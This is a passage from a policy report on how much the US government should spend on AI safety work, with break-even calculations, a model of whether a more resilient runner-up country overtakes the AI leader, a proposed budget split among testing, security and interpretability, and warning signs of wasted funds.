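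People who reject longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, can still accept this reasoning. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments should not rely on the longtermist argument because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

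Jones's sums differ from a $10 billion programme mainly because the two are based on different estimates of harm. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. A $10 billion programme would break even if it lowered the chance of that disaster by only three in a million. To break even against a $100 billion accident, it would have to lower the chance by ten percentage points.

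No experiment could detect a change of three in a million in the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Backers of a weak programme could claim such an effect as easily as backers of a good one, so Jones's argument supports a larger total but doesn't help anyone choose what to fund. The total also depends heavily on his starting figures. If the risk were 0.1% and spending could remove only a tenth of it, the simple calculation would give 0.05% of output, or about $15 billion a year, instead of 5%. That is still more than four times the federal budget for non-defence AI research.

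Another objection, from a reader of the forum post, is that some health charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the $10 million that Jones uses. This matters less to Congress, which routinely pays far more than $5,000 to protect an American, than to a donor who can send money anywhere.

The field also doesn't yet have the researchers or tested projects to use even Jones's lower figure, which is nearly three times the private investment in American AI in 2024. The first billion dollars would probably do more good than the three-hundredth. His estimate also doesn't show that the spending would help the United States lead, since research that prevented a global catastrophe would save Chinese lives too.

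### Could a more resilient runner-up overtake the leader?

Jackson's argument about net benefits is a reason to fund this work for the sake of national leadership, even if AI never causes a catastrophe. He divides AI competition into a sprint to build very advanced systems and a marathon in which countries receive the benefits and suffer the damage. The country that wins the sprint starts benefiting first, but it may also have large development debts, and its rivals can learn from its mistakes.

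In his main illustration, the runner-up gets the technology later and then enjoys the same benefits, but its costs are 5% lower because it prevents and contains damage better. When costs are nearly as high as benefits, this small advantage eventually puts it ahead.

His curves are only illustrative, but a simple formula captures the argument. This formalisation is the report's own. Let b be the yearly benefit of AI and c its yearly cost, with c smaller than b. The winner has a head start of T, and the runner-up's costs are lower by a share r. When the runner-up starts, it is behind by (b − c) × T. It then gains r × c on the winner each year, so it draws level, counting from the winner's start, after

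T × (1 + (b − c) / (r × c))

With b = 100 and r = 5%, the result depends heavily on the cost.

| Yearly cost, c | Time until the runner-up draws level | With a head start of 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.2 × T | 21 months |
| 50 | 21 × T | 11 years |
| 20 | 81 × T | 44 years |

If AI costs more than it yields, the head start is a disadvantage. With a yield of 100 a year and costs of 102, the winner loses 2 a year, while the runner-up, with costs 5% lower, gains 3.1. Jackson includes such a case, in which the winner falls further into debt every year.

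The argument therefore depends on AI's costs being high. Jackson writes that the incidents so far have been fairly cheap and have mostly hurt the people or organisations that caused them. If AI adds $310 billion a year to American output, as supposed earlier, costs of 90% of that gain would be $279 billion, equivalent to more than one CrowdStrike failure every week. Job losses and unrest could contribute to that total even if no computers crashed, but the country's costs are far below that level today.

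Some of Jackson's simplifications also favour the runner-up. He assumes that neither country's costs change over time, although the leader could copy its rival's precautions. He also assumes that the runner-up gets the same benefits as the leader once it has the technology. But if the contest continues and the runner-up always uses models 6.5 months older, its yearly benefit will be smaller. At a cost of 90, it loses its whole advantage if the older models are worth 4.5% less. At a cost of 20, it does so if they are worth only 1% less.

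The main illustration also assumes that the runner-up suffers no damage before it has the technology, though Jackson acknowledges in a note that the leader's accidents could hurt the runner-up during that time. If a share q of the leader's costs fell on the runner-up while it waited, the runner-up would need an extra T × q / r of time to draw level. With q = 10% and r = 5%, that extra time is twice the head start.

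People also value early gains more than late ones. If money a year from now is worth 5% less than money today, a country that starts 6.5 months late needs a net benefit about 2.7% higher to come out ahead over the long run. At a cost of 90, the runner-up's net benefit is 45% higher. At a cost of 20, it is only 1.25% higher, so by this measure the runner-up never overtakes the leader.

A country can profit from resilience even if no country overtakes another. At a cost of 20, or $62 billion a year in the example, cutting America's costs by 5% would save about $3.1 billion a year, enough to justify a large programme. A rival with the same advantage would need 44 years to catch up. The economic case for spending is therefore much stronger here than the case based on leadership.

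Most of the measures Jackson recommends also differ from the research discussed so far. He wants companies to limit how fast an agent can act and which systems it can reach. He wants power companies to keep manual controls, and data centres to be able to shut down one customer's AI without cutting off the others. These are forms of containment, so they belong to AI security, but companies that use AI would carry out most of them. Interpretability contributes little to this part of his case.

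### How to divide a budget

The break-even figures support a modest programme more strongly than a huge one. A programme costing $200 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one $5 billion accident every 25 years, or cut the yearly chance of such an accident by four percentage points. Its budget would equal about 6% of federal spending on non-defence AI research. The division below is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections, and it should change with later results.

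| Purpose | Yearly amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | $80 million | Staff and computing power for CAISI, repeat tests after repairs, public tests of agents |
| Security | $70 million | Trial attacks on laboratories, better detection of theft and copying, containment of agents |
| Interpretability | $40 million | Access to models' internals, blind trials with planted faults, the methods that do well in them |
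| Checking the results | $10 million | Records of what buyers and developers did afterwards |

Testing comes first because CAISI has already shown that it can find serious faults, and it has far less money than UK AISI. CAISI couldn't usefully spend eight times its budget next year, but doubling the budget annually would bring it to $80 million in three years. That would leave time to hire good people and to stop if the extra reports changed nothing.

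The security money would pay for shared work, and companies would still fund their own ordinary precautions. It wouldn't cover highly secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Congress would have better grounds to consider that expense if attackers in trials kept stealing weights despite cheaper defences.

Interpretability gets less money because the evidence that it changes decisions is weaker, though its best results may be yet to come. Part of the money could go to prizes, which pay only for results, as Matheny told Congress in 2023. A prize for finding planted faults that ordinary testers miss would reward useful tools instead of attractive explanations. University teams would still need grants for the computing power to compete.

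New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends spending $1.5 billion over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules and logic, for uses where safety is critical. The institute argues that the most versatile forms of machine learning aren't becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. At $300 million a year, this would cost more than the whole programme above. Neuro-symbolic AI deserves a place in the trials, but a commitment that large should wait for evidence that these systems outperform well-tested conventional ones on the same tasks.

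Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, recommends a wider range of work, including secure hardware and preparation for a world with many advanced agents. The attack on Hugging Face strengthens his case for research on agents. If the first blind trials went badly, moving money from interpretability to that research would be reasonable.

### Signs that money is being wasted

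An agency can easily waste a safety budget by renaming existing work. It might describe an old robotics grant as robustness research and report higher spending without hiring anyone or starting a new experiment. Congress can ask what share of the money went to projects that began after the budget increase, and whether a company had already planned to do the same work.

Rising pay without more output is another warning. If the budget doubles but the numbers of researchers and completed tests stay the same, agencies and companies are probably bidding for the same people. Training new specialists would then do more good than further grants. Unspent money is harder to interpret, because a careful agency may be waiting for good proposals. If money remains unspent for two consecutive years, the budget has probably grown faster than the field.

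The cost per changed decision can show that a busy programme is achieving little. Suppose CAISI spends $80 million in a year and its reports lead buyers or developers to change 40 decisions. Each change has cost $2 million, which is a good price for keeping a dangerous agent out of a power grid but too much for delaying an office chatbot. If the reports change no decisions, a larger budget will only produce more reports. The same test applies to interpretability research, which can improve its scores every year without ever finding a fault that someone then repairs.
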